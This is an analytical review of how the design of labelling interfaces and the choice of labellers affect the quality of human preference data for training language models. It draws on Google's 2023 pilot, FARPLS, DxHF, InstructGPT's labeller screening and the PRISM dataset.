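On the old screen, a labeller read an article from the web and picked the best of five summaries written by several language models and by people. The researchers interviewed the labellers about what made this difficult, then designed a new screen to address two of their complaints: the text was hard to read, and they wanted a quicker way to see where a summary overlapped with the article. The new screen was meant to be more readable, and it highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in the article and the summaries. A labeller who suspected that a name in a summary was made up could select it to see whether it appeared in the article.

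Each screen had its own batch of 500 articles, with three judgements per article. The labellers highlighted 1,836 words, or about 1.2 per judgement, and nearly two thirds of them were nouns. One labeller highlighted 509 words and another highlighted none. On the 71 articles that the two most active users both marked, only 22% of the words highlighted by one were also highlighted by the other.

### Lower agreement on the new screen

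Average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for the labellers' first choice fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. If labellers chose each of the five positions about equally often, raw agreement fell from 67% to 57%. Labellers who shared one standard but guessed on some articles would produce the same fall if the share they guessed on rose from 23% to 32%.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.13, because each screen's average covers 500 articles and has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Labellers also took longer on the new screen, and their times varied more.

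Over the last 100 annotations on the new screen, kappa averaged 0.52, up from 0.46. Gooding and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that agreement recovers as people get used to a tool. But a figure based on 100 articles has a standard error of about 0.05, so the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, it reversed a little under half of the loss in agreement.

This is a real drawback of switching, even if it is temporary. A team that changes screens in the middle of a project may get several hundred labels that are less consistent before its labellers get used to the new one. It could have them practise on articles it doesn't intend to use, and have some articles labelled on both screens to see when agreement has recovered.

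### Why the highlighter may not be to blame

Gooding and colleagues attribute the fall to the labellers' unfamiliarity with the new screen and to its harder task. The labellers had used the old screen for six months and had never seen the new one. The new screen also asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they chose, instead of picking one. Ranking takes more thought, and a labeller deciding which summary should come third may look at the first two differently.

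The articles also changed. If the second batch contained more sets of similar summaries, agreement would have fallen regardless of the interface. Google introduced the readability improvements and the highlighter together, so their effects can't be separated either.

The pilot therefore measured only the combined effect of at least five changes, a fall of 0.13 in kappa. The highlighter might have raised kappa by 0.05 while everything else lowered it by 0.18, or it might have caused the whole fall. To separate these effects, Google would have needed to test both tasks on both screens, with articles assigned at random and some practice beforehand. Comparing the two screens on the same task would then have shown the effect of the new design, but isolating the highlighter would also have required a version without it.

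The kappas for individual pairs of labellers contain a further clue. Their simple averages are slightly lower than the averages stated in the paper.

| Pairs of labellers | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller who never highlighted, with each of the others (5 pairs) | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| The other five among themselves (10 pairs) | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| All 15 pairs | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The whole fall in agreement occurred among the other five labellers. The sixth ignored the highlighter and lost no agreement, despite also having to rank summaries on an unfamiliar screen, so the highlighter may have caused the fall. But the sixth had agreed least with the rest to begin with. Perhaps the other five had developed shared habits during their six months on the old screen, and the new screen disrupted them, while the sixth had little agreement to lose. One person's results cannot settle which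 explanation is right.

If the second explanation is correct, the lower kappa may not mean the labels were worse, since shared habits raise agreement even when they are bad. The pilot had no labels from researchers for comparison, so it measured only how much the labellers agreed with each other.

Gooding and colleagues planned two further studies, one following labellers over a longer period and one keeping the task the same on both screens. Neither appears to have been published by October 2026.

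### Changed choices as a sign of uncertainty

The new interface also recorded how many times a labeller changed their choice of summary before submitting. An ordinary form records only the final choice, so it doesn't show whether the labeller chose immediately or switched several times.

Gooding and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between the number of changes and how well labellers agreed on an article. Their model allowed for differences between labellers and between articles. They interpret frequent changes as a sign of uncertainty. They call the correlation strong but do not give its size, and they did not test how well the changes would predict disagreement on new articles.

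A custom site could use such records while labelling is still under way:

1. The site saves each selection and the time at which the labeller made it.
2. It compares the number of changes with that labeller's usual number on the same task, since some people click while they think.
3. It sends the labels with unusually many changes to other labellers.

If this process flags one label in ten and two more people judge each flagged item, the number of judgements rises by 20%, compared with 200% if three people judged every item.

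Apple has data on how well a similar process can work. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) trained a model to predict which labels an expert would overturn, using 42,611 ratings of search results by 751 labellers. Its inputs included the time spent on a task, the length of the labeller's comment and the labeller's recent error rate. Given one wrong label and one right one, the model gave the wrong one a higher error score about 65–75% of the time, depending on the service. Checking music searches was 40% more efficient when auditors started with the labels that scored highest. But the model learned from experts' answers, and past performance was among the best predictors. A team collecting preferences can usually predict only whether labellers will disagree, which may be a matter of taste.

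De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded preference labelling in more detail in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 people on Prolific to judge 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, with three people judging each comparison. Their custom page blurred the text except where the labeller pointed the mouse, which let them record which words each person read and in what order.

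Labellers who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies, but returning to a passage was more common overall among labellers who agreed. Returning can therefore indicate careful checking or indecision, and a site that flagged every return would flag some of its most careful work. The differences were also small. People who disagreed read at 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for people who agreed, which is very weak evidence about any single label. Some people who tested the page complained that it slowed their reading, so the measurement itself affects the work.

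Response time is easier to collect, but it has similar problems. People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are usually faster than others, and some texts take longer to read. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same labeller. Their method learned well from simulated response times, but their language-model experiment used agreement between labellers instead. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that, for preferences between images, using response times and choices together worked clearly better than using choices alone. People can take in images much faster than two long answers. On Google's new screen, a long response time might also mean that the labeller had ranked four summaries instead of two.

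Uncertain labels can still be useful for training. OpenAI found in 2020 that its reward model generally got worse without low-confidence labels. For *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two Google researchers, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), used the same dataset to build four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the comparisons with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the range of agreement levels predicted unseen choices best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement did worst.

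Gooding and Mansoor argue that labellers agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a reward model learns only superficial differences from such pairs. It learns more from closer pairs, provided the labels contain some signal. Their paper is the closest thing to a follow-up to the pilot, though it did not test an interface. It suggests that a site should use labellers' hesitation to decide where to collect more judgements, and keep the labels it already has.

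### Praise from people on the payroll

All six labellers called the highlighter useful in written feedback, though one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that labellers may have felt they had to praise the new interface to keep their jobs. They write that a stable in-house team is good for engagement, but that the "power dynamic" of employing people directly is hard to remove. They also suggest that some labellers may not have used the tool because they were not yet familiar with it.

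Experiments outside labelling show that people flatter researchers even when no job is at stake. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore for *Yours is Better!*. In one experiment, an interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said she was working to improve the player on one of them. The men were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer her phone as the other one. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer hers, and some still preferred her video when the researchers had visibly degraded it.

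People also tend to favour a tool because it is new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), 48 people compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically, but one was labelled "new" and the other "old". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" one, while differences in performance were modest. Google's labellers had both reasons to be generous, and they had also helped to design the interface, so their praise is weak evidence that it helped them.

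Close contact with labellers helped OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022, but it has a drawback. Labellers who know a team well may report bugs promptly and still not tell it that a feature is pointless. Anthropic's labellers readily reported slow replies on Slack, but that fault was reducing their pay. A labeller has much less to gain, and more to lose, from telling an employer that its new design is useless.

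Anonymity offers limited protection in a group of six because researchers may recognise who wrote what. It can help to ask about specific events, such as which articles a labeller last used the highlighter on. Dell and colleagues cite similar advice from a study of Indonesian health centres, where patients withheld criticism from government workers. Gooding and colleagues recommend looking at how labellers use a tool as well as what they write about it, which is how they noticed that the highlighter was unused. Records of use are most reliable when nobody's job depends on them, since labellers who think Google counts their highlights may start highlighting words for show.

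## Experiments that redesigned the comparison screen

Other researchers have come closer than Google did in its 2023 pilot to changing only the screen. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides the design of a comparison screen into five stages: choosing which outputs to show, turning them into a visual form, displaying them, letting the labeller explore them, and recording an answer. Simple layout experiments change only the display or the way labellers answer. More ambitious designs also involve selecting and processing the outputs before anyone sees them, so they can help or mislead labellers in more ways.

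### The order of questions on a form

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a form. Every version asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All five covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three labellers per tweet, and everyone earned a fixed hourly wage. The table gives the share of labels that were "yes".

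| Version of the form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

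Labellers ticked the fewest boxes when both questions were on one screen. Perhaps someone who has ticked "hate speech" sees no need to tick "offensive language" as well. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. When the questions were split, each person saw up to 100 screens instead of 50.

Order mattered most when labellers went through all their tweets twice, once for each question. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when the question about offensive language came first and 54.4% when it came second, a drop that Kern and colleagues think may be due to fatigue. When the two questions alternated, putting hate speech second lowered its share by only 1.4 points. A simple calculation puts this at about two standard errors, but the true standard error is probably larger because labels from the same person tend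 to be similar.

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. The models differed little in accuracy, but the form clearly affected their predictions. On offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 to 0.75 with the other four, which agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. These figures are better evidence than agreement between the labels, because two versions with only three labellers per tweet would often disagree by chance. Training averages out many of the individual slips.

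This kind of layout effect should influence preference comparisons less than safety labels. If a layout makes labellers less likely to call anything offensive, it does so for both outputs in a comparison, and the shift largely cancels out. A safety label applies to a single answer, so the shift remains. When BeaverTails moved safety labels to a separate stage, the new layout may have changed how many answers labellers called harmful, apart from making the labels more accurate.

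### Two screens on Mechanical Turk

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two Mechanical Turk screens. Labellers sorted 3,177 segments of biomedical abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. A pathologist who had helped develop the categories supplied the answer key.

A co-author who had never designed a Mechanical Turk task built the basic screen. A crowdsourcing specialist had designed the advanced screen. It responded visibly to clicks, showed a colour-coded overview of the labels and had a time lock to stop people from rushing. A separate group of about 200 labellers used each screen and gave each segment 20 labels.

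Labels chosen by majority vote were right 47.7% of the time with the basic screen and 44.2% with the advanced screen. When He and colleagues excluded everyone whose work they had found poor and weighted the remaining votes by reliability, accuracy rose to 67.1% with the basic screen and 81.5% with the advanced screen.

The weighting method, one-coin Dawid-Skene, starts with provisional answers and estimates how often each labeller matches them. It then gives reliable labellers heavier votes, recalculates the answers and repeats. With five equally common categories, the weight of a labeller who is right with probability p is

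weight = log(4p / (1 − p))

Someone who guesses is right 20% of the time and gets a weight of 0. An accuracy of 25% gives a weight of 0.29, and 80% gives 2.77, so one labeller with 80% accuracy could outvote nine with 25%. Most people in this study scored between 20% and 30%.

With the same method and no labels removed, the basic screen led by 66.3% to 51.7%. The advanced screen therefore looks 15 points worse with the poor labellers' work included and 14 points better without it. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the screen, because the groups were different people and all of them had qualified on the basic version. It does suggest that when many labellers are close to guessing, finding the good ones matters far more than the layout. A preference project that collects one label per pair has no other votes to compare, so it would have to find good labellers with check items.

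### Left and right, scales and ties

Neither of these experiments involved comparing two answers, so they provide no evidence about which answer should be on the left, how many points the scale should have or whether to offer a tie. Later tests of more elaborate screens did not isolate these features either.

To estimate the effect of left-right order, suppose all labellers unwittingly give the answer on the left a bonus of 0.5 on the score scale. Between two equally good answers, they will choose the left one 62% of the time. An answer that should win 80% of the time will win 87% of the time on the left and 71% on the right. Shuffling the sides averages these out at 79%, so the bias does almost no harm, but a site that always puts the newer model on the left gives that model the whole bonus.

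A site that shuffles the sides and records them can also check for this bias without collecting extra comparisons. Without a bias, the left answer should win about half the time. Over 400 comparisons the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a left-hand share of 55% would suggest a bias.

The meaning of ties matters as well as their number. According to Shi, a 2017 screen for comparing clips of simulated agents had one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". A tie means the two clips are equally good, and training can count it as half a win for each. "Can't tell" gives no information about the clips, so the team has to leave the pair out of training. The middle buttons on Anthropic's 2022 screen did not separate ties from pairs of seriously flawed replies.

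A tie button also lets a tired labeller skip the work of comparing answers. Removing it doesn't make that person read more carefully, because they can pick a side at random. With the button, the team could at least identify who was avoiding the work from ties on check items where one answer is clearly better. Random picks are harder to detect because they are right half the time.

### Measuring label quality without an answer key

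Three experiments tested screens meant to help labellers compare outputs, and each needed some way to decide which labels were better.

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das et al., 2024) showed people some pairs twice and counted how often they made the same choice. This measure works for any kind of preference, but someone who always picks the shorter video would get a perfect score.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) told people to prefer the behaviour that took a simulated robot farthest right, with height as the tiebreaker. They used the simulator's score to determine the right answers. This test measures how well people can see and apply a rule, which is not quite the same as expressing a preference.

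*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and counted a choice as accurate if it matched the existing label. Each label came from a single labeller, although the paper describes the labels as the most popular votes. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with only about 63% of a sample of these labels.

| | FARPLS | Groupwise comparison | DxHF |
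|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Videos of a robot arm | Videos of a simulated hopping robot | Pairs of chatbot answers |
| People | 42, half on each screen | 10, each on both screens | 160, each on both screens |
| Baseline | Two videos side by side | Two videos at a time | Two texts side by side |
| Measure | Same choice on a repeated pair | Match with the simulator's score | Match with an existing label |
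| New screen | 89% | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| Baseline screen | 79% | 87.2% | 61.6% |
| Time | 39% longer in total | Fixed at 21 minutes per screen | 18 seconds longer per comparison |

An experiment can still be useful when its answer key is unreliable. Suppose the existing label names the better answer 80% of the time, with random errors. A labeller who picks the better answer about 69% of the time would then match the label 61.6% of the time, and one who picks it about 77% of the time would match 66.3%. The measured gain of 4.7 points would correspond to a real gain of about eight. Random errors in the key make an improvement look smaller, but a bias shared by the key and the new screen could show an improvement where there is none.

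### Pointing out differences between two videos

FARPLS (Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System) grew out of interviews with 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can into a bin. They had trouble settling on criteria, missed details such as slight collisions, and got bored, with one calling the work "incredibly tedious".

The new screen still played two videos side by side, but added buttons that let labellers jump to moments such as a collision or the can's highest point. A chart compared the most unusual measurement of each movement, such as its speed, with the range across all the videos. The system also showed very different movements first, so that labellers saw the whole range early on. After each repeated pair, labellers saw a message that praised them if they had been consistent and otherwise suggested taking a break if they needed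 one.

In the main experiment, each person judged 105 pairs and saw ten of them again along the way. Those using FARPLS made the same choice both times on 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% on the plain screen. If people were choosing between two options and every inconsistency came from a random slip, they slipped on about 6% of judgments with FARPLS and about 12% on the plain screen.

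The whole task took 31 minutes on FARPLS, 39% longer than the 22.5 minutes on the plain screen. By the standard measure from information theory, a label made with a 6% chance of a slip, as on FARPLS, carries about 43% more information than one made with a 12% chance. An hour of work would therefore have produced about as much information on either screen. FARPLS would still be the better choice where videos are scarce, or where labellers quit out of boredom, since people found it less boring and no more mentally demanding.

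The consistency gain may also overstate FARPLS's benefit. FARPLS told people whether they had just been consistent, which coached them on the measure used to evaluate the screen, while the plain screen gave no such feedback. The repeats were also drawn at random from pairs already labelled, so early pairs were more likely to be repeated. Because FARPLS put the easiest contrasts first, its repeats may have been easier to label consistently. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so their study does not show whether the more consistent labels would have produced a better one.

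Interviews afterwards showed that 18 of the 21 people who used the plain screen had overlooked the robot's power usage, and 14 had overlooked contact force. Yet their confidence in their labels did not differ significantly from the other group's, so asking labellers how sure they are will not reveal features they missed.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

The groupwise screen lets a labeller judge many clips in one decision. A ring-shaped chart on the left arranges the robot's movements by similarity, and clicking a segment selects a group. The right side plays two groups of clips. The labeller removes any clips that don't belong and chooses the better group. Grey lines on the chart suggest comparisons on which three versions of the reward model disagree, and coloured lines show the comparisons already made.

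Each decision produces several training labels. If one group has three clips and the other has eight, the system records eight preferences, so that every clip appears at least once. It doesn't record all 24 possible pairs because the researchers found that robots trained on every pair often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

The ten people in the study worked with reinforcement learning professionally and had half an hour of training. In 21 minutes on each screen, they produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. Their error rate was also slightly lower with groups, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%. One decision about groups can produce several preferences, so 86.7% more preferences does not mean 86.7% more decisions. The preferences from one decision are also right or wrong together, which makes them worth less than the same number of separate judgements.

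Robots trained on the groupwise labels scored 61% higher on average. With only ten people, the difference was not statistically significant, although groupwise labels produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases. People found the new screen more efficient but harder to use. The participant whose labels trained the best robot described the screen as "more cognitively demanding".

The 69.34% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract comes from simulated labellers, which selected groups using the clips' true scores. A real person would have to judge those scores by eye. The simulations are still useful because they separate the effects of grouping and exploration. When all the simulated labellers were limited to the same number of preferences, those that compared groups suggested by the software did worse than those that compared pairs. Grouping by itself increased the number of labels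 but not their quality. Simulated labellers that picked their own comparisons, from very bad movements to very good ones, had the highest average score, though their lead over those that compared pairs was not quite statistically significant.

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that the chart would scale to language models. Text is also harder to compare in groups, because a person can watch several short clips almost at once but has to read eight long answers one after another. The closest equivalent for text is probably InstructGPT's ranking screen, where labellers put four to nine answers in order.

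### Splitting two answers into linked claims

DxHF was designed for text. It tries to reduce how much a labeller has to remember while comparing two long answers. The software prepares each pair as follows:

1. It splits both answers into sentences.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about someone who has written and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.
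3. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation.
4. The software links claims with similar meanings across the two answers, and GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link.

The labeller first sees two texts and can press a button marked "decompose". Pressing it moves the texts to the edges of the screen, where they stay available, and shows their claims in the middle, with less relevant ones in lighter grey. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts in the other text.

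Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers on Prolific, who each did five comparisons on DxHF and five on a plain screen, in varying order. Their choices matched the existing label 66.3% of the time on DxHF and 61.6% on the plain screen. This gain of 4.7 percentage points rose to 6.4 after excluding those who said they were fully certain. The larger figure needs some caution because people rated their certainty after choosing, and the screen may have affected how certain they felt.

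The extra 18 seconds per comparison may well be justified. Labels that match a reliable standard 61.6% of the time are close to guesses, and by the information measure a label at 66.3% is about twice as informative. DxHF would then yield more information per hour of labelling whenever an ordinary comparison took more than 18 seconds, as reading two answers of five or more sentences usually does. However, the 4.7-point gain is only about two standard errors, so it may not be real.

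The experiment used ten pairs, each of which received about 80 judgements on each screen, so the results are fairly reliable for those pairs but much less so for others. The researchers had removed short answers, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. This was sensible for a test with ordinary Prolific workers, but it excluded the difficult technical answers that people might need the most help judging.

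A simulation gave a similar result. GPT-4o scored either whole answers or separate claims, and a formula turned the scores into the choices of a more or less erratic simulated labeller. Scoring separate claims helped most when the labeller was erratic. But GPT-4o also wrote the claims, so the simulation mainly shows that the model could use its own summaries.

### When help steers the judgement

Someone who reads only the list of claims can't react to anything GPT-4o left out. If the model drops a warning from a medical answer, the label will reflect the answer without the warning. To reduce this risk, Shi and colleagues told the model to use only words from the original, kept the claims in their original order and left the full texts on the screen. They did not test whether the changes the model still made affected people's choices.

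The examples in their own instructions to GPT-4o show how turning text into a list of claims can lose meaning. One sentence begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention" and goes on to say that drivers must still have their own ideas about what to do. The list leaves out "That's why", so the reader no longer knows that the sentence is a conclusion. It also splits the remark about ideas into two almost identical claims, which could make an answer look fuller than it is.

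A small bias in the screen could account for the measured gain. Suppose the screen makes the answer with the fuller list more attractive, and that answer matches the existing label on seven of the ten pairs. Moving 12% of people towards it on every pair would raise accuracy by 4.8 points, even if nobody read more carefully. There is no evidence that this happened, and matching the answers' lengths makes it less likely, but ten pairs are too few to rule it out.

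Shi and colleagues found that DxHF made people's choices less variable and closer to the consensus. They regard this as an advantage, but choices would also converge if everyone followed the same flawed summary. One participant worried that labellers might "not read the text as a whole", and the researchers accept that the screen is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

Researchers could test for steering directly by taking answers with a known serious error and deleting the claim that contains it from the lists shown to half of the labellers. If those labellers missed the error more often than people using a plain screen, the software's omissions would be affecting the labels.

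FARPLS could also influence people's preferences, though less obviously. Someone who has never thought about a robot's power usage may start to care about it after seeing a chart. This is probably an improvement if the robot will work in a factory. But if the aim is to learn what ordinary people want from a household robot, seeing the screen may have given them a preference they didn't have before. The groupwise screen avoids one version of this problem by hiding the reward model's predicted scores, so labellers cannot copy them.

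### What a marketplace template can show

A ready-made page such as Prolific's Task Builder is enough for some of these designs.

| Screen | Possible in a simple template | Needs custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues' forms | Each version, as a separate study | Random assignment within one study |
| Tie and "can't tell" options | Yes, as extra answers | Nothing |
| Advanced Mechanical Turk screen | The categories and instructions | Colour-coded overview and time lock |
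| FARPLS | Two videos and a choice | Jump buttons, and an order that depends on earlier answers |
| Groupwise comparison | Almost nothing | The chart, the editable groups and retraining between rounds |
| DxHF | A prepared list of claims | Links, highlighting and the "decompose" button |

Shi and colleagues built DxHF with D3.js, a library for interactive web graphics, but a team may not need its interactive parts at first. In a smaller test, 36 people each made three comparisons with the full version and three with each of two reduced versions. Their choices matched the existing label 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from 108 judgements and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the differences could easily be chance. The version without links is close to a static list of shaded claims, which a team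 could prepare in advance and upload as images.

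## Small trained teams and broad samples in InstructGPT and PRISM

Labels can only express the views of the people who provide them, however good the interface is. About 40 people labelled the data for InstructGPT, the 2022 models that extended OpenAI's method from summaries to almost any kind of request. PRISM, an academic dataset from late 2023, contains the opinions of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. OpenAI could train its labellers and answer their questions, but it had little evidence that other people shared their preferences. PRISM's broader sample let researchers compare groups of people, although each person spent only about 70 minutes taking part.

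### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI hired the InstructGPT labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier models, and some were sensitive or controversial. OpenAI therefore wanted people who would notice harmful outputs and who understood what different demographic groups might object to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes four criteria for choosing them:

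1. Candidates flagged text that could cause strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers measured how well the rankings matched theirs.
3. Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

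OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and comparisons and an average of 6 for the written responses, but made the final choice subjectively. It could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used the fourth question to assemble a team that could together cover many subjects.

The first and fourth criteria can conflict. Someone may know that a phrase insults people in her community, which is the knowledge the fourth criterion covers. If the researchers don't recognise the insult, flagging it lowers her agreement with them. The 75% cutoff was also demanding. In 2020, two OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, though the tasks were different.

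OpenAI kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who work full-time. It trained them and answered their questions in a chat room, as it had in 2020. During the project, OpenAI changed its instructions. It asked labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer different outputs at different times.

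### Ranking up to nine outputs

Labellers first rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On a second screen, they ranked all the outputs for the prompt from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality and left tied pairs out of the training data.

A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking 4 outputs yields 6 comparisons and ranking 9 yields 36. The labeller reads the prompt only once, as with OpenAI's four-way choices in 2019.

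The 36 comparisons provide much less information than 36 separate judgements would, because some follow from others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Measured in bits, a strict ranking of nine outputs contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent choices between two options. A single misreading can also make several comparisons wrong, eight of them if the labeller puts the best output last.

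At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model then overfitted after a single pass, which means it had learned the particular outputs in the data so closely that it predicted new choices worse. Each of nine outputs appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same output for eight separate updates. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

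loss for one prompt = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × (sum over all pairs of log P(preferred output beats the other))

P is the Bradley-Terry probability. Each prompt now contributes to one update, and the reward model scores each output once rather than once per pair. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The reward model trained this way predicted unseen choices much better. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts, a fairer measure of its size than the number of pairs.

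### Labellers left out of training

A reward model trained on 40 people's choices might learn their individual quirks. To test for this, OpenAI divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of choices by labellers in the group left out. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.45 and 0.39, so the models kept about seven eighths of their accuracy above chance when predicting the choices of new labellers.

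This is good evidence that the models had learned something the team shared. But the people left out had passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and had access to the same chat room, so a bias that OpenAI had selected for, or taught to everyone, would not have lowered the score.

OpenAI also hired a separate set of labellers from the same suppliers, but didn't give them the screening test or train on their labels. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on, about as often as the training labellers did. This test covered a slightly broader group of people, but it was easy to pass. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and people with quite different tastes can agree when one model is that much better. A harder test would compare two versions of InstructGPT trained on different people's labels.

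These unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the training labellers. Screening was evidently not necessary for high agreement, at least among people from these suppliers. The gap doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, because the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty. It also doesn't show that screening failed, since the main purpose of screening was to find people who notice sensitive content.

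These tests provide little evidence about people outside the two suppliers' workforces. Of the 19 labellers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

Even a random sample of 40 would miss some groups. If one person in 20 belongs to a group, a random team of 40 would include two members of it on average, and none 13% of the time. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison, so nobody could tell whether a labeller from such a group disagreed with the rest or had made a mistake. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that its labellers do not represent everyone the models affect. It claims only that the method can align a model with a particular group of people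 for a particular use.

### PRISM's 1,500 labellers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers through Prolific. They drew samples of around 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have dominated, as they do on Prolific.

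Labellers used a chat interface that the team had built on Dynabench, a platform for collecting data with live models:

1. The labeller filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model.
2. They began six conversations. Two could be about anything, two concerned something important to them, and two concerned something that people around them disagreed about.
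3. Up to four of the 21 models in the study answered the opening message. The labeller placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it.
4. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, with two responses to rate at each turn.
5. Afterwards, the labeller explained what had been good or bad about the conversation.

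PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses. The researchers gave labellers no guidelines on what made a response good, but they told the models to keep responses within 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less. Labellers earned £9 an hour, or roughly £16,000 in total before Prolific's fees.

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because scores can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. PRISM's scores are hard to compare between people, as were the ratings OpenAI gave up in 2019, but comparing one person's scores for responses on the same screen avoids much of this difficulty.

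| | InstructGPT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 | 1,500 |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Prolific, with quotas by country |
| Source of prompts | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The labellers |
| Standard | OpenAI's instructions | The labeller's own |
| Answer | A ranking of four to nine outputs | A score for each response |
| Contact | Training and a shared chat room | A survey and one task |

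### How much groups differed

People's backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, older people discussed elections more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested links between identity and topic, and found that 11% were statistically significant at a level that chance alone would reach 1% of the time. Still, most topics attracted a wide mix of people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious labellers asked whether God exists.

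The ranking of the models also varied by region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among labellers in Africa, Llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. These shifts are hard to interpret because only about 900 people represented the world outside the two national samples. Kirk and colleagues found that the top-ranked models differed noticeably between samples of 100 people by chance alone, so part of a seven-place shift may be noise.

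PRISM's sampling experiment is more directly relevant to the choice between small and broad groups. It let a group from the British or American sample pick its favourite model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly. Choices made only by American men tended to suit the whole population less well. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white, so an average over everyone can hide a loss to a minority.

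No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the American sample when it appeared beside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that one model should not be expected to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but 45% is well above the 25% that each model would get if people chose at random among four. If the three rivals were as good as each other, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a model with 45% would beat any one of them 71% of the time.

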